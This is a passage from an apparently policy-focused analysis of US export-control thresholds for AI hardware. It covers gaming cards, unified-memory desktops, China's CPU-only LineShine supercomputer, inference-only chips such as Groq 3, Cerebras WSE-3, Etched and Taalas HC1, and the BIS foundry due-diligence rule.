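Mining should have been easy to limit. Nvidia only had to recognise one fixed calculation that no game uses, it controlled the chip, firmware and drivers, and it stood to earn more by selling miners a separate product. AI would be harder to recognise because games now also use the matrix units, to sharpen images and generate extra frames. A firmware limit would have to distinguish a game's neural network from a chatbot's, and Chinese AI companies have more engineers and money than most miners had.

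Removing hardware is more reliable than limiting speed. The 4090 D has fewer working matrix units than the 4090, and a software change is unlikely to restore them. The 5090 D kept every core and lost only speed, so its restriction is more like the mining limiter. IAPS suggested that makers find technical ways to make gaming cards more distinct from data-centre GPUs, and the 2021 episode is a good reason to do that in the hardware.

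### Desktop computers with large memories

Some desktop computers can now hold much larger models than a gaming card can. Their CPU and GPU share one pool of memory, which is up to 128 gigabytes in Nvidia's DGX Spark and in computers with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395. Apple sold the 2025 Mac Studio with up to 512 gigabytes.

At 4 bits per weight, 128 gigabytes is enough for a model with around 200 billion weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone has been able to download since August 2025, fits easily. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights and takes up about 336 gigabytes, which fits on the largest Mac Studio. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion weights and needs two of them.

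Shared memory is slow, at about 260 to 270 gigabytes a second in the Nvidia and AMD machines and 819 in the Mac Studio. Many recent models reduce this problem with mixture of experts, a design that uses only a small part of the weights in each pass. V3 uses 37 billion weights per pass, or 18.5 gigabytes, so a Mac Studio can make at most 44 passes a second. By the same calculation, gpt-oss-120b could make up to about 100 passes a second on a DGX Spark. Actual speeds are lower but still fast enough for one person reading the answers.

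Training a frontier model on such machines is not feasible. A DGX Spark has a TPP of about 2,000, and at full speed it would need some 5,000 years to do the arithmetic that went into GPT-4. It also could not serve thousands of customers. But once a developer has published a model's weights, export controls on AI chips do little to stop a person or a small organisation from using the model. The Mac Studio's TPP is around 900, lower than that of an ordinary gaming card, so a rule that covered it would cover a large share of the computers on sale.

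### Whether to replace the marketing test

IAPS recommended that BIS keep the distinction between data-centre and other chips for now and look for a technical replacement. It argued that chip designers would get around any precise technical line and that nobody had proposed one that was good enough. Designers did get around such lines with the A800 and the H20. A technical line also covers products that nobody meant to control. CSET's *A Growing Yard* found that 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors, which are CPUs, appeared to meet the thresholds for the notice procedure. The distinction is also politically useful. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, supporters of the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips, defend it by saying that it covers data-centre GPUs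 but not gaming cards.

Nvidia also has its own reason to keep its gaming and data-centre lines apart, because fewer companies would pay for data-centre GPUs if gaming cards were good enough for large AI projects. IAPS warned that this incentive could reverse if gaming cards became the only way to sell to China's AI companies, and the Pro 5500 suggests that the incentive has at least weakened.

The main argument against the marketing test is that it ignores what the buyer will do with the card. Weimob has announced that it will put a workstation card in a cluster, yet the test would still class it as a workstation card. Nvidia's own range is not clearly divided either. It sells the RTX Pro 6000 in server and workstation editions with the same 96 gigabytes of memory, and advertises the series as running "From desktop to data center". The server edition is plainly a data-centre product, but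 whether the slogan makes the workstation edition one too is a legal question that measuring the chip would not settle.

BIS wrote the exemption with gamers in mind, and an $18,000 card with 84 gigabytes of memory goes well beyond that purpose. IAPS proposed that BIS refuse the notice procedure for any card that is highly suitable for large AI workloads, which would need no new definition. That works only for cards with a TPP of at least 4,800, because sellers of cards below that threshold don't have to notify BIS.

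A memory test would suit cards like this better. BIS could control any processor with at least 64 gigabytes of memory that it can read at 1,000 gigabytes a second or more. That would cover the Pro 5500, the Pro 6000, the H20 and the H100, whatever their makers called them. It would leave out the 5090, which has too little memory, and the shared-memory desktops, which read theirs too slowly. Nvidia could respond with a 63-gigabyte card, but the lost memory would matter to anyone running large models, and workshops in China would have to add memory to each card individually. The threshold would not work indefinitely. The 2025 Mac Studio already reaches 82% of the bandwidth limit and has eight times the memory limit, so a modest increase in bandwidth would bring a desktop computer under export control.

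## LineShine: a supercomputer whose CPUs do AI arithmetic

In June 2026 LineShine, a supercomputer at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, China, took first place in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. It has no GPUs and runs on 45,360 CPUs, each with matrix units and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that chipmakers mostly put in AI chips. It kept first place in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

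The TOP500 ranking uses High Performance Linpack, which tests how fast a computer solves a huge set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. LineShine reached 2.198 exaflops (billion billion operations a second), according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). That was about a fifth faster than the previous leader, El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory.

### The LX2 processor

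The fullest public account of the hardware is *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026), by Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist who helped found the TOP500. It describes a processor called the LX2, which has 304 cores on two pieces of silicon. The cores use the Armv9 instruction set from Arm, the British company whose designs are also used in most phones.

Each core runs ordinary software but also has two units for bulk arithmetic. The vector unit applies one instruction to a row of numbers. The matrix unit takes a column of numbers from one matrix and a row from another, multiplies every pair, and adds the products to a grid of running totals. *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (2026) puts the matrix unit's peak speed at about four times the vector unit's.

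For 8-bit numbers the grid has 16 × 16 totals, and the unit adds four products to each total in every clock cycle. One core can therefore do 1,024 multiply-accumulate steps per cycle, each of which counts as two operations. The clock runs at 1.55 billion cycles a second:

304 cores × 1,024 steps × 2 operations × 1.55 billion cycles = about 965 trillion operations a second

This agrees with Dongarra's figure of 1,920 trillion for a node, which is a computer with two LX2s.

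Each LX2 can read its HBM at about 4 terabytes a second, as fast as Nvidia's H20 and faster than the H100. But it has only 32 gigabytes of HBM, compared with the H100's 80. It also has 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which is much slower. The 70-gigabyte model from the earlier examples would need the HBM of at least three LX2s.

The HBM is also awkward to use, because it is split into eight parts, one for each group of 38 cores. *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group read from its own part at 450 gigabytes a second, from the other piece of silicon at 170, and from the node's other processor at 45. Programmers therefore have to keep data next to the cores that use it.

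Published accounts disagree about how many nodes LineShine has. Zhang and colleagues ran their program on 20,480 nodes, which *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) calls the full machine. Dongarra and *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper about simulating a brain on LineShine, both give 22,680. The larger number is almost certainly right for the machine ranked in the TOP500, which lists 13,789,440 cores, or exactly 22,680 nodes at 608 cores per node. The smaller number may describe an earlier stage of construction.

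### Scoring the LX2 under US rules

The LX2's total processing performance (TPP) is easy to calculate from the published speeds.

| Number format | LX2 speed (trillion operations per second) | LX2 speed × bit length | H100 speed | H100 speed × bit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 60.3 | 3,859 | 67 | 4,288 |
| 16-bit | 241.2 | 3,859 | 989.5 | 15,832 |
| 8-bit | 960 | 7,680 | 1,979 | 15,832 |

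The highest product counts, so the LX2's TPP is 7,680, which is 60% above the 4,800 line in 3A090. It is also higher than that of Nvidia's A100, the chip that the line originally matched. The entry applies to CPUs too, and its exemption for chips not designed or marketed for data centres would not cover the LX2, whose only known use is in a supercomputing centre.

However, the LX2 is over the threshold only because of its 8-bit speed. Nvidia's H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, whereas the LX2 is four times as fast. If its designers had made it only twice as fast, its TPP would be 3,859, and it would train models just as fast, because training mostly uses 16-bit numbers. Its classification would then depend on performance density. It would need a licence if its advanced logic covered less than about 650 square millimetres, and a notice to BIS if the area were between that and about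 2,400. Dongarra does not give this area, so an outsider could not classify the chip.

Limits that refer to GPUs would not cover the LX2. A law or treaty that capped the number of GPUs in a data centre would not restrict LineShine, which has none. It is debatable whether the LX2 would meet the definition that Sastry and colleagues use, high-end data-centre chips "targeted at AI use cases", because LineShine's designers present it as a machine for both simulation and AI.

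Even the memory test that would cover Nvidia's workstation cards would not cover the LX2, because it requires 64 gigabytes of fast memory and the LX2 has only 32. Covering the LX2 would take a second limit, based on bandwidth alone and set above the RTX 5090 gaming card's 1,792 gigabytes a second.

### How well it does AI

LineShine loses its lead at low precision. The HPL-MxP benchmark sets the same kind of problem as Linpack but lets the computer do most of the work at low precision and correct the result afterwards. El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflops on it, and LineShine came fourth with 7.92. TOP500 attributes this to LineShine's CPU-only design, which has no dedicated low-precision accelerators. The LX2's matrix units can do low-precision arithmetic, but they are only four times as fast at 16 bits as at 64 bits, compared with about fifteen times for the H100. LineShine's HPL-MxP score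 was 3.6 times its Linpack score, which is close to the most its hardware allows.

LineShine draws about 42 megawatts on the Linpack test and does 52 billion operations per second per watt, about 15% fewer than El Capitan's 61 billion. If each machine draws the same power on HPL-MxP as on Linpack, LineShine does a third as much work per watt as El Capitan on HPL-MxP. LineShine's processors have a combined peak speed of 10.9 exaflops at 16 bits, the same as about 11,000 H100s. By Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s, a data centre with 11,000 would draw about 13 megawatts.

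Zhang and colleagues carried out the best-documented AI training run on LineShine. They trained a model with 6.3 billion weights that reconstructs satellite images from very compressed versions. After ten warm-up steps, 40,960 LX2s averaged 1.54 exaflops over ten training steps, 15.7% of their theoretical 16-bit speed. For comparison, they list a language-model run on 12,288 of Nvidia's A100s that reached 2.17 exaflops, 55% of peak. Each A100, a GPU from 2020, did nearly five times as much arithmetic per second as an LX2.

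Immature software probably explains some of this gap. With the vendor's maths library, one training step on a single node took 51 seconds. The researchers cut it to 26 seconds by choosing which data to keep in HBM, to under 8 by rewriting the matrix routines, and to 5 by overlapping calculation with communication and other overheads. Some GPU runs in their comparison also did poorly, including one on 6,144 H100s that reached 23% of peak.

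The other documented run trained models with over a billion weights that predict the forces between atoms. Dongarra adds that users submitted 14 LineShine projects for the 2026 Gordon Bell prizes, the main awards in supercomputing, and that several used AI. These are scientific models, much smaller than large language models such as DeepSeek's V3.

LineShine could still train a larger model. At the 1.54 exaflops that Zhang and colleagues measured, the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations behind GPT-4 would take about five months. This assumes that a far bigger model would run as efficiently, which nobody has shown. Even if it did, LineShine would be well behind current AI clusters. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer* cites an estimate of 498 exaflops for Colossus, the cluster of the American company xAI, which is about 45 times LineShine's peak.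 Harold's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500, and it did it without GPUs* attributes the first place to "scale, not AI efficiency", and the benchmarks support this.

### Other CPUs that have taken in AI hardware

*Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing* (2020) examined what was then an open question: whether enough scientific programs multiply matrices to justify matrix units in general-purpose processors. Chip designers have since added these units anyway, mainly for AI, and have combined CPUs with AI hardware in several other ways. The scores below are calculated from the makers' specifications.

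| Chip | What the designers combined | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu A64FX, 2020 | CPU with vector units and HBM | about 220 | 1,024 |
| Intel Xeon 6980P, 2024 | CPU with matrix units | about 4,200 | up to 845 |
| LX2, 2026 | CPU with vector units, matrix units and HBM | 7,680 | about 4,000 |
| AMD MI300A, 2023 | CPU cores and a GPU in one package | about 15,700 | 5,300 |

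Fujitsu designed the A64FX for Japan's Fugaku, which led the TOP500 from 2020 to 2022. Meyer, Pleiter and colleagues expected it to be the first chip with Arm's scalable vector instructions, which the LX2 also uses (*Lattice QCD on upcoming Arm architectures*, 2019). The A64FX has fast memory but no matrix units. Zhang and colleagues report that an AI training run on 16,384 A64FX chips reached about 2% of peak speed. The LX2 is a large improvement for a CPU by that measure.

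El Capitan uses AMD's MI300A, which has CPUs and GPUs in one package but as separate circuits. According to slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026), more than 99% of El Capitan's performance comes from the GPUs. The CPU cores run the operating system and the parts of a program that are hard to run in parallel. In the LX2, by contrast, each CPU core contains a matrix unit.

Intel's approach matters most for export rules because so many customers buy its processors. Since 2023, Intel has built matrix units called AMX into its Xeon server chips, and each core does 1,024 steps per cycle, as many as an LX2 core. A 60-core Xeon from 2023 running at 1.9 billion cycles a second has a TPP of about 1,870, which helps to explain why CSET found Xeons that appeared to meet the thresholds for the notice procedure. The 128-core Xeon in the table has a TPP of about 4,200 at its base clock speed and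 would exceed 4,800 at 2.3 billion cycles a second. Ordinary server processors are now reaching that threshold, as office computers once reached the MTOPS limits.

The server processors are still much worse than AI chips at reading memory. Intel and AMD have agreed on a common set of matrix instructions for future processors, which TechSpot reports they intend for smaller models and quick responses, not to replace GPUs in large-scale training. Matrix units are also spreading through consumer devices. *SMEPilot* (2026) lists Arm matrix units in Apple's M4 and recent phone processors from MediaTek and Qualcomm, as well as in newer versions of Huawei's Kunpeng 920 server processor.

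LineShine therefore shows that a CPU and an AI chip can be fully merged, but that the result is much less efficient at arithmetic on the short numbers AI uses. A company that paid its own electricity bill would have little reason to buy LX2s for training language models. A shortage of accelerators can't fully explain why China built the machine anyway, because Chinese engineers could get roughly as many as LineShine would have needed. The researchers who trained the atomic models also used another Chinese exascale machine, which has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each, or about 45,000 in all.

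The design also has advantages for science. LineShine leads a second benchmark, HPCG, in which speed depends mainly on memory and communication, with 22.0 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop) to El Capitan's 17.4. It reached 80% of its theoretical speed on Linpack, compared with 50 to 65% for the three American exascale machines, according to ServeTheHome's *Arm CPUs Take Number 1 in Latest Top500 List with Chinese LineShine*. Programs that combine simulation with AI also don't have to copy data between a CPU and a GPU.

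### Inside the definition, outside US reach

Anyone with Dongarra's report can classify the LX2 in a minute, but the result has no legal effect in Shenzhen. If a Chinese company designs a chip, has it made in China and sells it to a Chinese supercomputing centre, nothing is exported and the seller doesn't need a licence from BIS. Better definitions would not help, because the sale is outside US jurisdiction. The US government can only act earlier in the supply chain, by limiting the machines, software and memory that Chinese chipmakers can buy.

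Whether it still has any such hold over the LX2 depends on who made the chip, which is not public. Dongarra writes that the manufacturer and the manufacturing process are "not stated". Jon Peddie Research's *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs* calls the processor Huawei's, and ServeTheHome reports the same belief more cautiously. The evidence is circumstantial. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* reports that the project's pilot phase ran on Huawei's Kunpeng servers, and the researchers who trained the atomic models used KML, Huawei's maths library for Kunpeng processors. The chip could also be a joint design by Huawei and the Shenzhen centre, or the work of another state-backed group.

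Even less is known about where the chips were made. Tom's Hardware names SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, as the obvious candidate, using its 7-nanometre-class process. It reaches that conclusion only by elimination, because TSMC and the most advanced lithography machines are off limits, and it assumes that nobody obtained the chips from TSMC under another name.

LineShine also needs more than 360,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Dongarra does not identify their maker. In *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*, an article for the state-run Global Times, Ma (2026) calls the machine fully domestically developed. If that includes the HBM, the US controls on memory sales since December 2024 would not stop China from building a second LineShine, but they might if the stacks came from a foreign supplier before the controls.

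Jon Peddie Research argues that a credible exascale system made entirely from domestic components is what the export controls were meant to prevent. That is fair for weapons design, which BIS gave as a reason for the 2022 rules and whose simulations use 64-bit arithmetic, LineShine's strength. Work on the hardware began in 2023, the year after those rules. The controls look more effective for AI. LineShine's LX2s together have less than 5% of the TPP of the Ascend accelerators that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026.

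A treaty, by contrast, would cover China's own chips, under whatever definition the two sides agreed, because China would be a party to it. If the treaty set a TPP threshold of 4,800, LineShine would count as 45,360 AI chips, and inspectors would have to find them. Chinese centres stopped submitting their fastest machines to the TOP500 around 2021, and outsiders learned of two earlier exascale systems, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, only from scientific papers. LineShine is public because China chose to submit it. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory, but inspectors could not yet do this for the LX2 because they would not know which factory to visit.

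## Chips built only to run AI models

The LX2 is a general-purpose processor with added AI hardware. Other designers have instead left out whatever is not needed for inference, which means running a finished AI model rather than training one. Dropping the circuits that only training uses lets a designer either save power or add more arithmetic circuits, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inference chip startup Etched launches with $800M in funding* (2026).

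Demand is now large enough to fund several designs for chips that only run AI models at once. OpenAI spent about two years on one called Jalapeño, designed exclusively for running language models (Shan, Xie and Nanos 2026, *OpenAI Jalapeño*). It multiplies matrices in broadly the same way as Google's AI processors (TechInsights, *OpenAI Jalapeño*), so an exporter could score it as easily as a GPU. Chips from Groq, Cerebras, Etched and Taalas are harder to score.

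### Groq: the model in on-chip memory

Ordinary computer memory, called DRAM, sits on separate chips and stores each bit as a small electric charge. HBM is a type of DRAM. SRAM, the other main kind of memory, takes up far more room because it needs several transistors for each bit, but designers can put it right beside the arithmetic circuits, which can read it much faster than DRAM. The Groq 3 processor uses 500 megabytes of SRAM instead of HBM. According to Nvidia, this SRAM supplies 150 terabytes a second, about 45 times the rate of the H100's memory.

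Nvidia reportedly paid $20 billion in December 2025 to license the technology of Groq, an American start-up, and introduced the Groq 3 the following March (CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) gives both dates). The chip is now in full production, in racks of 256.

Nvidia rates a tray of eight chips at 9,600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 1,200 trillion per chip. Multiplying 1,200 by the operations' bit length, 8, gives each chip a TPP of 9,600. That is twice the 4,800 threshold in 3A090, so exporting the chip to China requires a licence whatever its die size.

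The Groq 3's TPP is 40% lower than an H100's, but TPP doesn't account for the chip's memory, which is fast but very small. The 70-gigabyte model from the earlier examples would need 140 Groq chips just to hold its weights. A whole rack holds 128 gigabytes, less than a single mainstream data-centre GPU, according to More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*. ServeTheHome reports that each chip also works as a router and that the software schedules every calculation and transfer in advance, which helps hundreds of chips work as one.

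If the 140 chips read their shares of the weights one after another, a pass through the model takes 0.47 milliseconds, so one user could get about 2,100 passes a second, compared with 48 from an H100. A test of Google's Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights, supports this estimate. The same calculation gives a ceiling of about 4,800 passes a second for that model at 8 bits per weight, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* reports that the rack produced about 3,400 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Nvidia ran the test on a private system before release.

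The January 2026 memory limit of 6,500 gigabytes a second does not exclude Groq 3 chips, because it counts only DRAM. The chips can reach some DRAM elsewhere in the tray, but even if an exporter counted all of a chip's external links as memory traffic, the total would be only 2,500 gigabytes a second. The chip is therefore under both limits for case-by-case review, though it reads its own memory at 23 times the speed the memory limit allows. It still does not qualify for that review, because it came out after the rule did. Groq's first chip, which has a TPP of 6,000 and reads its SRAM at 80 terabytes a second, might qualify.

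### Cerebras: a wafer as one chip

Chipmakers normally cut each silicon wafer into dozens of chips. Cerebras, another American company, leaves most of the wafer in one piece. Its third-generation processor, the WSE-3 of 2024, measures 46,225 square millimetres, about 57 times the area of the H100's die. It has 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes a second. Unlike the other chips in this section, it is also meant for training. Cerebras sells complete systems and rents out computing time on systems it owns, and in 2026 it announced a joint inference system with AMD.

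Cerebras advertises 125,000 trillion operations a second, but that figure appears to assume that the wafer can skip most multiplications by zero. Each core can do eight 16-bit multiply-accumulate steps per cycle. At about 1.1 billion cycles a second, the speed on dense matrices, which is the speed BIS counts, would be:

900,000 cores × 8 steps × 2 operations × 1.1 billion cycles = about 16,000 trillion operations a second

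That gives a TPP of about 250,000, as much as sixteen H100s. Even this lower estimate is more than 50 times the 4,800 line.

The wafer's performance density is about 5.5 (250,000 divided by 46,225), which is below the 5.92 threshold and less than a third of the H100's 19.4, because SRAM takes up so much of the silicon. If Cerebras cut the wafer into pieces the size of an H100, each would have a TPP of about 4,500 and the same density. A seller could then send them to China after notifying BIS, without an ordinary licence. Yet each piece would read its on-chip memory at about 370 terabytes a second, more than twice as fast as a Groq 3. The estimate depends on the clock speed, and an 8% increase would push the pieces over both the TPP and density thresholds. Still, BIS would be refusing the wafer because it is one object, not because its silicon has a high performance density.

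A cap on the number of chips would have the opposite problem. A data centre with 1,000 wafers would count as having 1,000 chips but could do as much arithmetic as about 16,000 H100s. Rules that add up TPP, like the January 2026 quota on exports to China, avoid this.

### Etched: the transformer bet

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design in which the model repeatedly compares each word with those before it. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip that could run only transformers. Etched calculated that only 3.3% of the H100's transistors do matrix multiplication. The H100 has 528 matrix units with 512 multiply-add circuits each, and each circuit takes about 10,000 transistors, for a total of 2.7 billion out of the chip's 80 billion. Etched argued that a chip for transformers alone could leave out many of the other transistors and fit in more arithmetic circuits.

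Etched has since given up the restriction to transformers. Sohu could not run older kinds of neural network, such as those for image recognition, according to TechRadar's *Transformers would take over the world*. Two years later the company described its hardware as "architecture-agnostic" and said it was running Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer (StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $300M at a $10.3 Billion Valuation* (2026)). Customers with contracts worth over $1 billion probably did not want to rely on model design staying the same. Etched shipped its first rack in July 2026 to Jane Street, a trading firm, according to StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $700 Million at a $21 Billion Valuation* (2026).

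Outsiders can't score Etched's chip yet because *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) gives no absolute speed, die area or memory bandwidth. Etched says the arithmetic circuits run at less than half the usual voltage. Since power depends on the square of the voltage, that should cut the energy per operation to a quarter or less, so the chip can fit more arithmetic circuits without overheating. Etched says the chip has several times the arithmetic density of existing AI chips.

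Even at the H100's density, 250 square millimetres of logic would reach a TPP of 4,800, so 3A090 almost certainly covers the chip. At three times that density, an 800-square-millimetre die would have a TPP of about 46,000, more than double the limit for case-by-case review. The 2024 design, which may differ from the current chip, had 144 gigabytes of HBM, according to TechPowerUp's *AI Startup Etched Unveils Transformer ASIC Claiming 20x Speed-up Over NVIDIA H100* (2024). That is about as much as the H200, which has a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second.

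### Taalas: the model in the wiring

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, builds a model's weights into the chip during manufacture. Its HC1 can run only Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's openly available model with 8 billion weights. The chip measures 815 square millimetres, has 53 billion transistors and draws about 200 watts, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026). A separate block of SRAM holds each conversation's working memory and small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour.

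Taalas's HC1 chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, according to company co-founder Bajic in *The path to ubiquitous AI*. Bajic admits that storing most weights in 3 or 6 bits makes the answers somewhat worse. To put a new model on the chip, Taalas changes two layers of metal out of more than a hundred, which takes about two months.

So far the public has had little more than an online test service. The HC1 is a test chip, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Taalas planned to put a frontier model on a second-generation chip, the HC2, this winter. AMD completed its purchase of Taalas on 17 November 2026 for about $2.9 billion, nearly half of it conditional, according to a Korean news report, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026).

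Taalas has given its chip's speed in tokens but not in operations, so the TPP has to be estimated from the work the chip does. One pass through 8 billion weights takes 16 billion operations, so 17,000 passes a second take 272 trillion operations a second. If the numbers entering each multiplication are 8 bits long, the TPP is about 2,200 and the performance density is 2.7. A chip with those scores can be exported to China without a license or a notice.

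That figure may be far too low, because TPP measures what a chip could do at full capacity. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each token goes through them in order, so with a single user most of the chip may be idle at any moment. If other users' tokens could keep all 32 layers busy, the TPP would be up to 32 times as high, about 70,000, and the chip would need a licence.

It is also unclear what counts as an operation. Bajic told The Next Platform that a single transistor stores a 4-bit weight and multiplies by it, but he kept the method secret. One possible method is to multiply each input once by all 16 possible weight values and have each transistor select the right product. The chip would then do few ordinary multiplications, and a designer could argue that it has few multiply-accumulate steps for BIS to count.

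| Chip | Status in late 2026 | TPP | Performance density | DRAM bandwidth | 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 | Full production | 9,600 | Irrelevant above 4,800 TPP | None of its own | Licence needed |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | On sale and for rent | about 250,000 | about 5.5 | None on the wafer | Licence needed |
| Etched | First racks delivered | No figure | No figure | No figure, but has HBM | Licence almost certainly needed |
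| Taalas HC1 | Online test service | 2,200 to 70,000 | 2.7 to 85 | None | Unclear |

### Analogue, optical and neuromorphic chips

Some laboratories and start-ups are trying to run neural networks without ordinary digital arithmetic. An analogue in-memory chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. The input arrives as a voltage. By Ohm's law, the current through the cell is the voltage times the conductance, so the cell multiplies the input by the weight. Currents from many cells flow into one wire and add up. A grid of cells therefore multiplies a whole matrix by a set of inputs in one step, and converters turn the results back into digital numbers.

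Optical chips do something similar with light. One common method encodes the inputs in beams, passes each beam through a tiny device that dims or shifts it according to a weight, and adds up the light at a detector. Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells. Their circuits send each other short pulses, or spikes, and compute only when a spike arrives.

TPP is calculated from operations per second and bit length, and neither is very clear for these chips. The voltages in an analogue chip have no bit length. Their useful precision depends on electrical noise and on the converters, so the chip's maker could defend several different figures. The number of operations a neuromorphic chip performs depends on how many spikes its input causes, so its peak speed is a poor guide to its normal speed. Since 2023, 3A090 has referred only to "digital processing units", so BIS would have trouble applying it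 to the part of an analogue or optical chip that does most of the computing.

This gap doesn't matter much yet. In 2023 IBM researchers ran a speech-recognition model with 45 million weights on five analogue chips. At 9 million weights per chip, the small Llama model in the HC1 would need nearly 900 chips. In 2025 Lightmatter, an American company, described an optical processor that did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second and ran BERT, a language model from 2018. Taken at face value, those figures give it a TPP of about 1,050. Intel's Hala Point, a neuromorphic system from 2024, has 1,152 chips that together do 20,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or a TPP of about 140 per chip. Researchers have adapted a language model with 370 million weights to run on the same kind of chip, but the model is about one two-thousandth the size of DeepSeek's V3.

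Ansari leaves neuromorphic, optical and quantum hardware out of the taxonomy of governance mechanisms, but cites researchers who consider governing neuromorphic systems already urgent. Judging by these demonstrations, governing them is not urgent for controls on frontier AI. But a government that waits until such a chip can run a large model will then need a new measure, and BIS took about a year to replace its first one even for GPUs.

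### Easy to recognise, awkward to score

Specialised chips solve the problem that gaming cards pose. People buy chips like the Groq 3 and HC1 only to run AI models, and their makers market them for that purpose. The marketing test could still fail for less powerful chips if manufacturers put fixed-model chips in toys, cars or household robots. Such a chip with a TPP below 4,800 would be exempt as a consumer product, though a buyer might be able to remove thousands of them and put them in servers.

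Writing a rule that anticipates every design is harder. One fix for chips like Groq's would be a limit on on-chip memory that combines size and speed, for example 100 megabytes readable at 50,000 gigabytes a second. A limit on size alone would also cover server CPUs such as AMD's EPYC 9684X, which has 1,152 megabytes of cache, more than twice the Groq 3's memory, but reads it at perhaps a tenth of the speed. For chips like the HC1, BIS could count the operations that an ordinary processor would need to do the same work, as the estimate of 272 trillion does. An independent laboratory could measure that by running the chip with as many users as it can serve, without knowing how the circuits work.

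If a chip's model is fixed, an inspector could learn which model it runs by identifying the chip. That would be unusually strong evidence of what a data centre was doing, although the HC1's adjustable extra weights weaken it. The disadvantage is that a customer can keep running the model after its developer has corrected or withdrawn it.

An HC1 cannot train a new model because most of its weights are fixed, but it could generate text for another model to learn from. Groq's and Etched's chips can load new weights, so they could also do a large part of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the developer then adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. An exemption for inference-only chips would therefore free other hardware for the rest of the training.

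These chips mainly affect how widely people can use a model once it exists. At 17,000 tokens a second, one HC1 can write about 1.5 billion tokens a day. The Next Platform expects each HC2 to hold 20 billion weights, so running DeepSeek's V3 would take about 34 chips. Ansari notes that most hardware mechanisms target training, and that nobody has yet developed a comprehensive framework for governing inference.

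Such chips would also make large-scale use harder to detect. Bajic puts the HC1's power use at a tenth of a conventional system's. If that holds for larger models, a site could do the work of a 6-megawatt site with 5,000 H100s on only about 600 kilowatts, and power lines would do little to help inspectors find it.

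## The foundry rule: identifying AI chips by how they are made

Since January 2025, BIS has presumed that almost any advanced processor leaving a factory is an AI chip for data centres, unless the companies handling it can show otherwise. The performance thresholds in 3A090 still define what BIS controls, but foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, often could not tell whether a chip met them. BIS therefore gave foundries tests based on what they can observe.

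### Why a foundry cannot read off a chip's speed

A designer sends the foundry a layout file, which describes the shapes to print on each layer of silicon. The foundry would have to reverse-engineer billions of these shapes to find the matrix units. Even then it would not know the final clock speed, or how many units the designer will switch off after testing. Nvidia's RTX 5090 and 5090 D have the same number of cores, but their advertised AI speeds differ by 29%. BIS (2025) adds in the preamble to the January 2025 rule that contracts may forbid a foundry from analysing the file.

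The foundry may also never handle the finished product. Many designers have the bare pieces of silicon, called dies, sent to a separate packaging company, which can join several dies together, as in AMD's MI325X, and add high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

In 2023 BIS warned foundries that a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM probably needed a licence, whatever the customer said about its speed. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the 3A090 criteria, and that a customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packager build it into a larger product.

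Some customers also hid who they were. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, cites TSMC-made chips that ended up with Huawei as an example of Chinese firms buying through intermediaries. In the same month as the foundry rule, BIS added 14 companies in China and two in Singapore to its Entity List of organisations that exporters need a licence to supply.

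### The presumption and how to overcome it

The rule covers logic chips (processors of all kinds, but not memory) made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or with three-dimensional transistors. A foundry or packager that wants to export such a chip must treat it as a 3A090 chip "designed or marketed" for data centres. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a law firm's summary, stresses the "designed or marketed" part, because without it many chips would qualify for the exemption that covers gaming cards.

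One way to overcome the presumption is for the chip to come from a designer BIS trusts. BIS started with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek as well as Boeing and the payments company Block. Other designers can count as "authorised" if they are headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, have no parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and let the foundry report their orders to BIS every quarter. The foundry must also vet them, for instance by checking whether the company has a website and whether its phone number and address are in the same country.

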